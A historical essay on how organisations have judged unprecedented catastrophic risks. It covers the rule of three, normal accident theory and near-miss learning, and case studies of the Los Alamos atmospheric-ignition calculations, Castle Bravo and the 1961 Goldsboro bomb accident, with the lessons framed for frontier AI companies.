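# Governing catastrophic technologies that have no precedent: the historical record and what it offers AI companies

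## What makes a risk unprecedented, and why that is hard for an organisation

An unprecedented risk is a possible harm of a kind that has never occurred, so there is no accident record from which to estimate its likelihood. Several times since the 1940s, organisations have had to decide how much of such a risk to accept, sometimes when the whole world was exposed to the result. Physicists building the first atomic bomb asked whether its heat might ignite the atmosphere. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to judge the safety of large power reactors before any of them had suffered a serious accident. Molecular biologists in the 1970s wondered whether the bacteria they were altering could start an epidemic, and physicists at Brookhaven and CERN later had to respond to claims that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Frontier AI companies, the private developers of the most capable general-purpose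 AI models, are in a similar position today.

A rare risk is not unprecedented if it has a record. Air crashes are rare now, but they were once common enough to study. Downer (2017), in a *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, gives 51 fatal accidents for 1929. Investigators studied the wreckage for decades, and anyone can now calculate a rate by dividing crashes by flights. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that tests and models alone could never establish reliability as high as a modern jetliner's. Airlines know their aircraft are that reliable because the aircraft have flown so much. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) describes the industry as becoming "victims of our success", since people who learn mainly from accidents learn less as accidents become fewer.

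A known hazard at a new scale falls between these. American utilities took their reactor design from the nuclear navy, whose reactors were smaller and did not have to run at full power for long periods. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the utilities then enlarged the design to an unsafe size to make electricity cheaper. They could learn a good deal about pumps and valves from naval experience, but less about a core many times larger. According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), Perrow later listed the traits of "error-avoiding" systems, starting with experience with the scale of operation. People have to judge how far an old record still applies to a bigger machine, and those with a schedule to keep have a reason to overestimate how much it does.

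### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system has run n times without failure, where n is large, and each run has the same independent probability p of failing. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate consistent with the record at the usual 95 per cent standard. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the highest consistent failure rate is about 3/n.

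Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented this "rule of three" to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. They credit it to a 1983 paper co-written by the statistician Hanley and recommend it for samples larger than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below 3 per cent, which is a much weaker claim than saying it doesn't happen.

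Testing for catastrophic failures takes an impractical number of trials. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or roughly 8,200 years at one trial a day.

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who had long directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, did the same kind of calculation for reactors in *Science and Its Limits* (1986). Light-water reactors, the most common type, had run for about 700 reactor-years before the core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By the rule of three, that record could have shown only that the yearly chance of a melt was below about 1 in 230 per reactor. Another 1,500 reactor-years followed without a melt. Weinberg noted that even if the true chance were 1 in 1,000 per year, a run that long would happen 22 per cent of the time. If 500 reactors ran without a melt until 2000, one could say with 95 per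 cent confidence that the yearly chance was no higher than 1 in 3,000 per reactor. But with 500 reactors running, that would still allow a melt every six years on average. The clean run did last until 2000. In 2011 three light-water reactors melted at Fukushima, which the bound had not ruled out. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, was of another type and so was not counted.

Chernobyl illustrates a deeper problem with the rule, which assumes that every trial has the same p. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. If those flights had been identical trials, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 12 per cent. They were not identical, and *Challenger* took off on a colder morning than any shuttle before it. When each new system differs from the last in some way that might matter, n starts again from one, and a single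 clean trial rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Anyone who wants to count the earlier trials has to argue from theory that the differences are harmless, because the record cannot show it.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, studied how to estimate, from a sample, the probability that the next observation will be something not yet seen. They proved that no method can estimate this probability to within a given proportion of its true value for every possible distribution, so one has to assume something about the distribution's shape first. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on cases where no events have been observed, recommends stating openly what one already believes and why. Supposedly neutral starting assumptions give conflicting advice, and an upper bound chosen for caution can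 mislead later decisions that rely on it.

Worldwide harm poses a further difficulty, because anyone still alive to consult the record will find no such catastrophe in it. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* points out that nobody could test by experiment whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, since a bad result would leave no one to observe it. The bomb physicists at least had a theory good enough to calculate with, which the biologists of the 1970s lacked. But calculation introduces the danger of model error, a mistake in the theory or arithmetic behind a risk estimate, which may be more likely than the accident itself.

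### Questions that science can state but not answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Weinberg called a question "trans-scientific" if it can be stated in the language of science but science cannot answer it. His first example was low-level radiation. Extrapolation from high doses implied that 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators then accepted for the public, would raise the mutation rate in mice by 0.5 per cent. Checking this directly would take about eight billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, and 195 million even at 60 per cent.

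Weinberg's second example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Analysts could combine the known failure rates of components, a method now called probabilistic risk assessment, and estimate a probability such as one in ten million per reactor per year. Nobody could run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to check it. Even if that experiment produced no accidents, the rule of three would put the upper bound at three times the analysts' figure. Nor could anyone prove that the analysts had thought of every way for the reactor to fail. Weinberg considered this a reason for suspicion in itself. It is probably the more serious problem for a new technology, because further testing of components narrows the uncertainty about their failure rates but doesn't account for failures the analysts missed.

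Weinberg's essay *Science and Trans-Science* appeared in *Minerva*, and a reader replied in a letter with the same title that Weinberg had mixed up questions inherently beyond science with questions beyond the science of the day. An organisation needs to know which kind it faces. Pausing to do research makes sense if research could settle the question, but otherwise somebody has to decide without an answer.

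Weinberg proposed that scientists first settle everything that evidence can settle. The remaining questions would go to something like a court hearing, where opposing sides cross-examine each other before a board with power to decide, because he thought a scientist's opinion did not carry its usual weight on such questions. He also reported Harold Green's objection that the public's representatives usually come to these hearings knowing less than the applicant. Weinberg thought the agency's staff could make up the difference, but Green thought the staff tended to side with the applicant.

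### Normal accidents and high reliability

A second body of work concerns what organisations do with the knowledge they already have, and much of it grew out of Three Mile Island. The accident there in March 1979 started Perrow thinking about risky systems, and he concluded that trying harder would not have been enough. He writes in *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of his theory, that four things failed at the plant. Three of them had failed before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted.

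Perrow traced this to two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and in a fixed order with little slack, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but not very complex. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a teacher falls ill, another can take the class. A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal", meaning inevitable, even if rare. He wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign those systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

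He also found a dilemma about authority that reorganising does not seem to remove. Tight coupling calls for central command because there is no time to confer, but complexity calls for discretion lower down because only the people at the controls can make sense of what is happening. An organisation that wants someone to be able to halt the work has to choose where to put that power, and either choice has drawbacks.

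By Perrow's own standard, normal accident theory explains less than its fame suggests. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway. He did not count *Challenger*, the chemical leak at Bhopal, Chernobyl or Fukushima, because he thought managers had made large and avoidable mistakes, often under production pressure. This is the pressure from schedules, rivals, war or profit to treat safety work as delay. The operator at Fukushima eventually admitted that it had received warnings of the earthquake and tsunami danger and ignored them.

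At Berkeley, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin took up the opposite question. According to *The beginnings of HRO research*, they studied air traffic control, electricity grids and the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers to learn whether some hazardous organisations ran nearly free of error and, if so, how. Ordinary trial and error could not explain learning in groups where, in a phrase quoted in *Organizing for Reliability*, "the first error was the last trial". The psychologist Karl Weick became the school's best-known theorist. Its methods, as a philosopher outlines them in *High reliability organizations* (2019), include redundant channels, authority for the people closest to a problem, a strong safety culture, constant training, study of near misses and rehearsal of imagined failures.

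Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near-accidents in the US nuclear forces. He found the high-reliability account inadequate, and gave three reasons in a conference paper, *Limits of safety*. Extra safety devices in a complex organisation often share a hidden weakness and fail together. Tight coupling spreads a failure quickly. The organisation's members also have parochial interests, which limit what it learns from its close calls. This last reason is Sagan's main addition to Perrow, and of the three it applies most easily to organisations that do not run reactors or similar systems.

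The same history also supports the opposite of his verdict. Many alarming incidents and no accidental nuclear war could mean that the country was lucky, or that the defences held. More incidents of the same kind would not settle the matter, and only an accidental nuclear war would prove the pessimists right. Whichever reading is correct, the high-reliability school's model is hard to apply to unprecedented risks, because the organisations it is based on get a great deal of practice. An aircraft carrier's crew launches and recovers aircraft day after day and sees small errors all the time. A team about to do something for the first time can copy the crew's culture and drills, but it has no regular supply of small errors to correct.

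### Drift and near misses

The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the *Challenger* launch decision to the normalisation of deviance rather than to bad management. By this she meant the gradual acceptance of a departure from safety norms because no disaster has yet followed. On earlier flights, engineers had seen and recorded hot gas eroding the rubber O-ring seals in the shuttle's boosters. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in the cold. By then the burden of proof had reversed, and those who wanted to wait had to show that the launch was unsafe.

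*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to AI companies and draws four mechanisms from Vaughan and later writers. These are production pressure, false assurance from past success, a gradual softening of relations between overseers and the people they oversee, and structural secrecy, in which division of labour and reporting lines keep a warning from reaching the person who could act on it, without anyone hiding it. None of these mechanisms requires bad intent. Vaughan argues that the managers who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe, whereas Perrow classed the disaster as an avoidable mistake. Replacing the managers would help if Perrow is right but might change very little if Vaughan is.

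This kind of drift can only happen where a norm already exists. Barkett and colleagues observe that mature industries built their norms over decades, often after accidents, while in a new field whatever the industry already does becomes the baseline. They also concede that, because they chose disasters as their cases, they can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Perrow criticised accident inquiries in general for the same reason. Investigators blame the conditions they find at the wrecked plant, but nobody visits the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

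An organisation that has had no accidents is usually advised to study near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. The wind, the time of day or an empty road had prevented a disaster. These releases are evidence about a kind of disaster that the country had not yet had, and they are much better than no evidence.

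*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how organisations try to learn when they have little history to draw on. One strategy is to learn more from the event itself, by having many people examine it from different positions and look for different lessons. The Flight Safety Foundation, drawing on March, advises airlines to treat a single incident as a detailed story instead of one data point. The other strategy is to simulate experience, by working through events that almost happened or could have happened. This explains the "or fewer" in the title, since a near miss is less than one observation of a disaster.

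Both strategies depend heavily on how people interpret the evidence. When a pilot swerves and misses another aircraft, the event is evidence both that collisions can happen and that pilots avoid them. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers tend to draw the more reassuring conclusion. In one of their experiments, participants rated a project manager whose mission had escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose mission had simply succeeded. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* adds that people faced with a rare event fall back on wishful thinking and existing beliefs, and that those who think they have nothing to learn seldom learn. Some dangers also produce no near misses. If a collider could make an object that would consume the planet, years of ordinary collisions would not produce a partly formed one to study.

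### Trial and error against foresight

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought it a serious mistake to try to work out every danger before starting, which is the obvious policy when the record is empty and near misses are ambiguous. He wrote *Trial Without Error* (1979) as a letter to *American Scientist*, dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began. He argued that there is no learning without error, and that forbidding any trial that lacks a guarantee would prevent people from doing anything new. Such a rule would have blocked the steam engine. Early models are seldom reliable, and later ones improve because people find the faults in use.

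Wildavsky's stronger argument is that the harms that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred, so guarding against all of them uses up the money and attention a society needs to cope with whatever it failed to foresee. He argued that it also favours large, uniform organisations, which make large, uniform mistakes. He called the capacity to recover from surprises resilience, contrasted it with anticipation, and thought his contemporaries had far too much faith in anticipation.

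He did not want resilience alone, and in the same letter he allows for precautions against the most likely or most dangerous evils. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner state the condition most clearly in an earlier essay, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), where they write that when the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

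By that test, an organisation should rely on foresight to avoid igniting the atmosphere and on trial and error to deal with a leaking valve. Most of the hard cases fall between these two, and Wildavsky's warning still applies to them. "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left," he wrote, and people can use theory to imagine more disasters than any organisation could guard against. Someone has to choose which ones to take seriously, and that person will often work for the organisation that wants to go ahead.

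### Five questions to ask of each case

The choice therefore depends on an organisation's safety structure, meaning the people, committees, rules and powers by which it judges and limits the dangers of its own work. These structures have ranged from a few physicists with a calculation to a permanent inspectorate, and they can be compared using five questions.

1. Who named the danger? It may have been someone doing the work, a rival, or a member of the public who read about it in a newspaper. Where structural secrecy is strong, a warning from inside may exist for years without reaching anyone who can act.

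2. Who judged it, and who appointed them? Independent review means judgement by people who neither do the work nor answer to those who want it done. With an unprecedented risk this is hard to arrange, because the few people who understand the danger are often the ones creating it.

3. Could they stop the work? Stop authority is the recognised power to halt or delay work on safety grounds. The Thiokol engineers could object, and did, but the launch went ahead.

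4. What could outsiders see? Weinberg's hearing is of little use if one side holds all the documents.

5. How was the judgement later tested? A good outcome proves little, since one clean trial is compatible with almost any level of danger. Better tests are a later calculation by other people, new evidence about the hazard, or records that show how near the organisation came to harm.

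## Los Alamos and the fear of igniting the atmosphere, 1942–1954

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists at Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber among them. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that Oppenheimer went on to direct, did not yet exist. The group soon became interested in a much more powerful weapon, later called the hydrogen bomb. Heat from an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, would make light nuclei fuse and release still more energy. Teller asked what that heat would do to the air.

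Air is about four-fifths nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei repel one another electrically, but in a hot enough gas some collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to fuse too, the burning could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that if Teller was right, a secret German test could have caused the disaster just as easily as an American one.

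Oppenheimer took the question seriously enough to cross half the country by train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday at a lake in Michigan. Compton was a leading authority on how hot matter loses energy as radiation, the process most likely to stop such a reaction. He later recalled that the two men agreed on the need for more experiments (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

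Bethe meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei would penetrate each other and react. In a 1991 interview, which the journalist John Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding it "just incredibly unlikely." By his account, Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer once he got back from Michigan. Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos to work out more fully. Bethe believed that Compton never saw either calculation and went on worrying for years.

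The whole safety structure was a few colleagues, all working on the bomb, who checked one another's calculations. Its one real strength was that the warning came from someone doing the work and reached the man in charge almost at once.

### What the physicists knew before the first test

The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, took place on 16 July 1945. People usually cite the calculation in Los Alamos report LA-602 as having shown that the test was safe. But the report is dated 14 August 1946, more than a year after the test, so it was not what persuaded Oppenheimer to go ahead.

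The evidence about the earlier work is thinner. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943, known mostly from references elsewhere. David Hawkins, who completed the laboratory's technical history in 1947, wrote that the problem received careful attention early in the project. The one result he gives is that, at an assumed temperature of three million electron volts (MeV), or roughly 35 billion degrees, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was about 100 times what the physicists thought they would need to ignite a hydrogen bomb. Because Hawkins was writing after LA-602, the figure of 60 may not date from the war, although the method clearly does.

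The physicists had better evidence for how fast a fireball would lose energy than for how fast nitrogen would fuse. According to Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, secret wartime experiments with an accelerator at the University of Notre Dame supported Compton's estimates of the energy loss. Wiescher and Langanke write that no measurements existed for the fusion of nitrogen. The physicists had to estimate the reaction rate from theory, using a method that Teller and George Gamow had developed in the 1930s to study stars.

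In October 1945 Edward Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time and may have exaggerated the earlier doubt to make the new certainty look better. Still, he had helped do the earlier analysis, and three months after the test he was conceding that it had been less secure than he would have liked.

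People at the test site mostly joked about the danger. Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, the chemist who advised the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, had heard the jokes a few minutes before the explosion. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, he first thought the atmosphere had ignited. Bethe told Horgan that the possibility never entered his mind, and that he was worrying about whether the bomb's initiator would work.

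### Bridgman's objection

The question came back in early 1946, when the US Navy was preparing Operation Crossroads, a series of tests at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands that included an underwater explosion. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote to Bethe that the bomb might start a fusion reaction in the sea. Bridgman worked on high pressure and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, so he did not dispute any particular calculation. He objected that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what may happen far outside known territory, and that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a huge catastrophe looked very weak. He also feared that the public would turn against science if it later learned that the assurances had rested on flimsy evidence.

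The laboratory forwarded the letter to Groves in March, and there is no sign that it changed the plans. The admiral commanding the tests publicly assured people that the bomb would not turn the sea to gas, blow a hole in the seabed or, as Wiescher quotes him, "destroy gravity".

Bethe (1946) gave a much better answer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that same month. A bomb contains far more inert material than explosive, so the air or water around it reaches only about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million, and even there the most likely reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. Stars keep burning because their great bulk traps radiation. A small hot region of water would lose its heat almost immediately, and even at stellar temperatures the reactions would produce at least 10²⁶ times too little heat to replace it. Bethe also considered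 a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily, and found that even the strongest possible one would leave the heat produced many powers of ten too low.

Bethe also drew on evidence from stars, which contain all the elements that are common in air and water. If any of these elements reacted readily at temperatures up to 20 million degrees, the stars would have burned them up or would shine more brightly. Bethe called this evidence only supplementary, because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

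This is a good argument against a fire in the air or sea, but it doesn't fully answer Bridgman's point, which was about processes that nobody had thought of. Bethe partly conceded the point when he wrote that any improved bomb would need its own detailed check before a test.

### Report LA-602

The Navy held its underwater test on 25 July 1946. Three weeks later, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin completed LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. The report remained secret until the 1970s.

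They looked for any temperature at which air would burn, not just the temperatures bombs could reach, which Bethe had considered in the *Bulletin*. For a reaction to spread, each newly heated region must gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. If it fell below 1 at some temperature, air heated to that point could ignite.

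The gain came first. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the most energetic likely outcome is a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, with 17.7 MeV released. The average gain per nucleus is then

½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV per second,

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and σ is the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds in a hot gas, and the half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

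Nobody had measured σ, so the three physicists followed their stated policy for unknowns of "exaggerating the dangers". They took σ to be the full geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), as if every collision caused a reaction. For comparison, the measured cross section of nitrogen for neutrons, which are not electrically repelled, peaked at about an eighth of a barn. One version of the calculation used 2 barns at every energy, and another reduced the figure at low energies to allow for the repulsion between nuclei. The physicists also assumed that every reaction released the maximum 17.7 MeV and that all of this energy stayed where it appeared. They found that neither steam from a heated ocean, which would add hydrogen to the air, nor further reactions set off by fragments of the first ones would add enough to matter.

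The loss occurs because fast nuclei knock into electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. Nuclei share energy with one another faster than with electrons, so the electrons stay cooler than the nuclei and radiate less than they would at the same temperature, and the calculation allowed for this too.

At low temperatures, air loses far more energy than it gains. As the temperature rises, the gap narrows, and the safety factor falls to its lowest value, about 1.6, just beyond 10 MeV. At that point, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, air would still lose energy 60 per cent faster than it gained it. The report's summary calls this disquieting. But 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees, about 100,000 times the temperature that Bethe expected in the air around a bomb.

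A bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume of air, since energetic particles would escape from a small one. The three physicists considered a sphere 57 metres in radius. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air, and at most about 1 per cent was likely to. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Even in a sphere that large, radiation would collide with hot electrons on its way out and take more energy from them, which would damp the burning within a few hundred metres. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the summary's claim that this would make a chain reaction in air "impossible".

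The report's last page is more cautious than its first. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller conclude that it is "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but they allow a "distant" chance that the air could burn in some less simple way than the one they had analysed. They warn that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. They call further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

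Some of that work followed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where a new cyclotron started up in 1952, the year of the first hydrogen bomb test. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist, used it to measure nitrogen fusion. Wiescher and Langanke report that the true probability of fusion was smaller than the geometrical value, so the assumption had overestimated it, as intended. Zucker recalled that, for security reasons, nobody directly told him and his colleagues why the measurements were needed.

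In 1975 a magazine article by the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear, and Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, sent the government a response from the Livermore weapons laboratory in California. A fuller answer came in 1979, 34 years after Trinity, when Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, also of Livermore, worked out the conditions under which a planet's air or sea could detonate. They found that neither could do so on Earth under any circumstances. An ocean with 20 times the real concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, could burn if a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off. They were insiders, since Wood was a protégé of Teller's, but they published in an open physics journal, where anyone could look for mistakes.

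### Did Compton set a limit of three in a million?

The story usually includes a probability, which comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement, where the novelist Pearl Buck described an interview with Compton. As AI Impacts quotes her, Compton said that he would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in one million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Later writers have sometimes miscopied the figure; Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

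Bethe replied in 1976 that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. There had never been any such probability, he wrote, because ignition was "simply impossible". The magazine Nautilus notes that many of Compton's quotations in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. AI Impacts, however, points out that Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and never disputed it, and concludes that he probably did accept a three-in-a-million risk. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that is an expected toll of about 7,000 deaths, not counting future generations.

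The lack of a record is only weak evidence against the story, but the physics also counts against it. The known calculations compare one energy rate with another, so a safety factor of 60, or of 1.6, isn't a probability, and nothing in LA-602 would convert it into one. If air can't burn under the stated assumptions, the only remaining chance of disaster is that the model is wrong, which physicists later put into a formula during the dispute over particle colliders. A figure of three in a million would have to be somebody's estimate of that chance, and there is no record of anyone making one. Compton might have named a limit in conversation, but it seems unlikely that anybody calculated a number to compare with it.

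Compton's power to enforce a limit is doubtful as well. In 1942 Oppenheimer reported to him, so a refusal at the lake might have had considerable influence. By the time of Trinity, Oppenheimer reported to Groves. Nobody had the specific job of stopping the test if the calculation showed a danger. There was only a general understanding that no sane person would go ahead, which would probably have been enough if the danger had been clear, but much less useful if the result had been ambiguous.

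### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos made a serious mistake in a related calculation nine years after Trinity. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected six, according to a caption the *Bulletin* later added to Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb. Ord puts the expected yield at five megatons.

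The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, which a neutron can split to produce tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. They treated lithium-7 as inert and removed much of it beforehand. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7, into helium, tritium and another neutron. The lithium-7 left in the bomb therefore produced additional fuel, and according to Ord it contributed more energy than the lithium-6 did.

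The explosion threw up pulverised radioactive coral, and the wind carried it east over inhabited atolls. It fell like snow on Rongelap, where people had no warning and children played in it. American ships evacuated the islanders about two days later, when many already had radiation sickness and burns. The authorities let them go home in 1957. Many of those exposed as children later developed thyroid tumours, and in 1985 the community left again because they no longer believed the island was safe. The ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 of the crew fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

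Ord uses Bravo to question the earlier success. The Bravo scientists had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion, yet they still made a major error. Ord argues that the world should have demanded less than a 1 per cent chance of such an error in the ignition calculation, and that Bravo makes it hard to believe the laboratory met this standard.

The comparison is partly fair. Bravo's yield was about 2.5 times the prediction, which is more than the 1.6 margin in LA-602. An error that large would have used up the margin if bombs could have heated the air to 10 MeV and the inputs had been best guesses. But the inputs were pessimistic, and bombs could not come close to that temperature. At the temperatures Bethe discussed, the calculation could have been wrong by many powers of ten without changing the conclusion.

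Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that a reaction nobody had measured was as strong as it could be, while the Bravo team assumed that a poorly understood reaction contributed nothing. The Bravo team's approach may be reasonable for predicting a yield, but it is a bad way to decide how far away people need to be. If the planners had used the rule in LA-602 to set the danger zone, they would have counted all the lithium-7 as fuel, and the zone would have been much larger.

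Bridgman's objection holds up better in this comparison than Ord's percentage does. Exaggerating every quantity doesn't account for a process that the analysts left out, which was also Weinberg's worry about reactor estimates. The designers knew that the bomb contained lithium-7 but left its main reaction out of their calculations.

### Checking a calculation in secret

Secrecy limited who could check the ignition calculation for a physical process it had overlooked. Ord notes that an ordinary academic paper receives more outside review than the calculation did, and that scientists who badly wanted their country to have the bomb were open to motivated reasoning. Teller had raised the alarm, which is evidence of his honesty, but he was also the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb when he co-wrote the report that cleared it.

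Officials outside the laboratory did ask about the danger. AI Impacts quotes one scientist who complained that a mention of it had got into a document sent to Washington, where every so often somebody noticed it and sent the question "back down the ladder". The officials had nobody else to ask, so the question went back each time to the people who had already answered it.

The project could have sought outside scrutiny without publishing anything. Ord suggests that it could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, or asked separate physicists to analyse the problem without seeing the first answer. The cost would have been trivial for a project that was developing several methods of enriching uranium at once in case some failed. Finding independent reviewers would have been harder. In April 1943 Groves sent a five-member committee to review the Los Alamos research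 programme, and one member, the physicist John Van Vleck, had been at the Berkeley meeting where Teller first raised the question.

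## Safety engineers inside the US nuclear weapons programme

Engineers at Sandia, a laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico, designed the parts that arm and fire American nuclear weapons, while Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear parts. A weapon had to explode when the president ordered it and at no other time, even in a plane crash or a fire. The Los Alamos physicists had to answer their question about the atmosphere only once, before a single test, but the Sandia engineers' problem was permanent. No accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, so the engineers had no failures of that kind to study.

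The two demands conflict, because any lock that prevents an accidental explosion might also prevent an intended one. This hardly mattered with the first bombs, because crews kept the fissile material in a separate capsule until they needed it. In the late 1950s the laboratories moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, whose plutonium or uranium core is permanently inside the explosive. These were ready for immediate use, which suited the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's bomber and missile force, because it wanted some aircraft on constant alert.

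In 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". But the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) recounts that Carl Carlson, a young Sandia physicist, concluded in a survey the next year that absolute safety was impossible if the weapons were to be useful. He thought safety was therefore "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". He put the chance of a spontaneous explosion, leaving out human error, at one in a hundred million. He also warned that people might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

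### Two bombs at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. Both had their arming switches set to "safe".

The first bomb behaved much as it would have over a target. Pins kept its generator from starting, and the crew could pull them out before an attack using cords that ran from the aircraft. As the aircraft tore apart, the cords pulled out the pins. The parachute opened, the batteries came on, and the bomb went through its normal sequence until the arming switch blocked it. The bomb landed almost intact.

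The second bomb's parachute did not open, so the bomb fell freely. Its timer never started the high-voltage battery. When the bomb hit the ground, the shock turned the switch's indicator to "armed" but also broke the contacts needed to carry the current.

In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised a safety group at Sandia, reviewed the 1961 accident. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) quotes his conclusion that this type of bomb "did not possess adequate safety" for use on bombers flying on alert. Of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, one had no effect in the air and the aircraft's break-up defeated two others. That left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" to prevent a catastrophe.

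The switch did exactly what its designers intended, so Goldsboro can also count as a success. The second bomb weakens that reading, because it showed that a crash could move the same type of switch to the wrong position. The two failures may be unlikely to happen in the same bomb, since a bomb under a parachute lands more gently than one in free fall. But the designers had planned for neither, and according to the National Security Archive, switches of this type had failed in other incidents.

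The Air Force went on flying armed bombers around the clock. In January 1966 one collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain, and in January 1968 another crashed near Thule, Greenland. Both accidents scattered plutonium. The flights ended only after Thule, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

### The requirements of 1968

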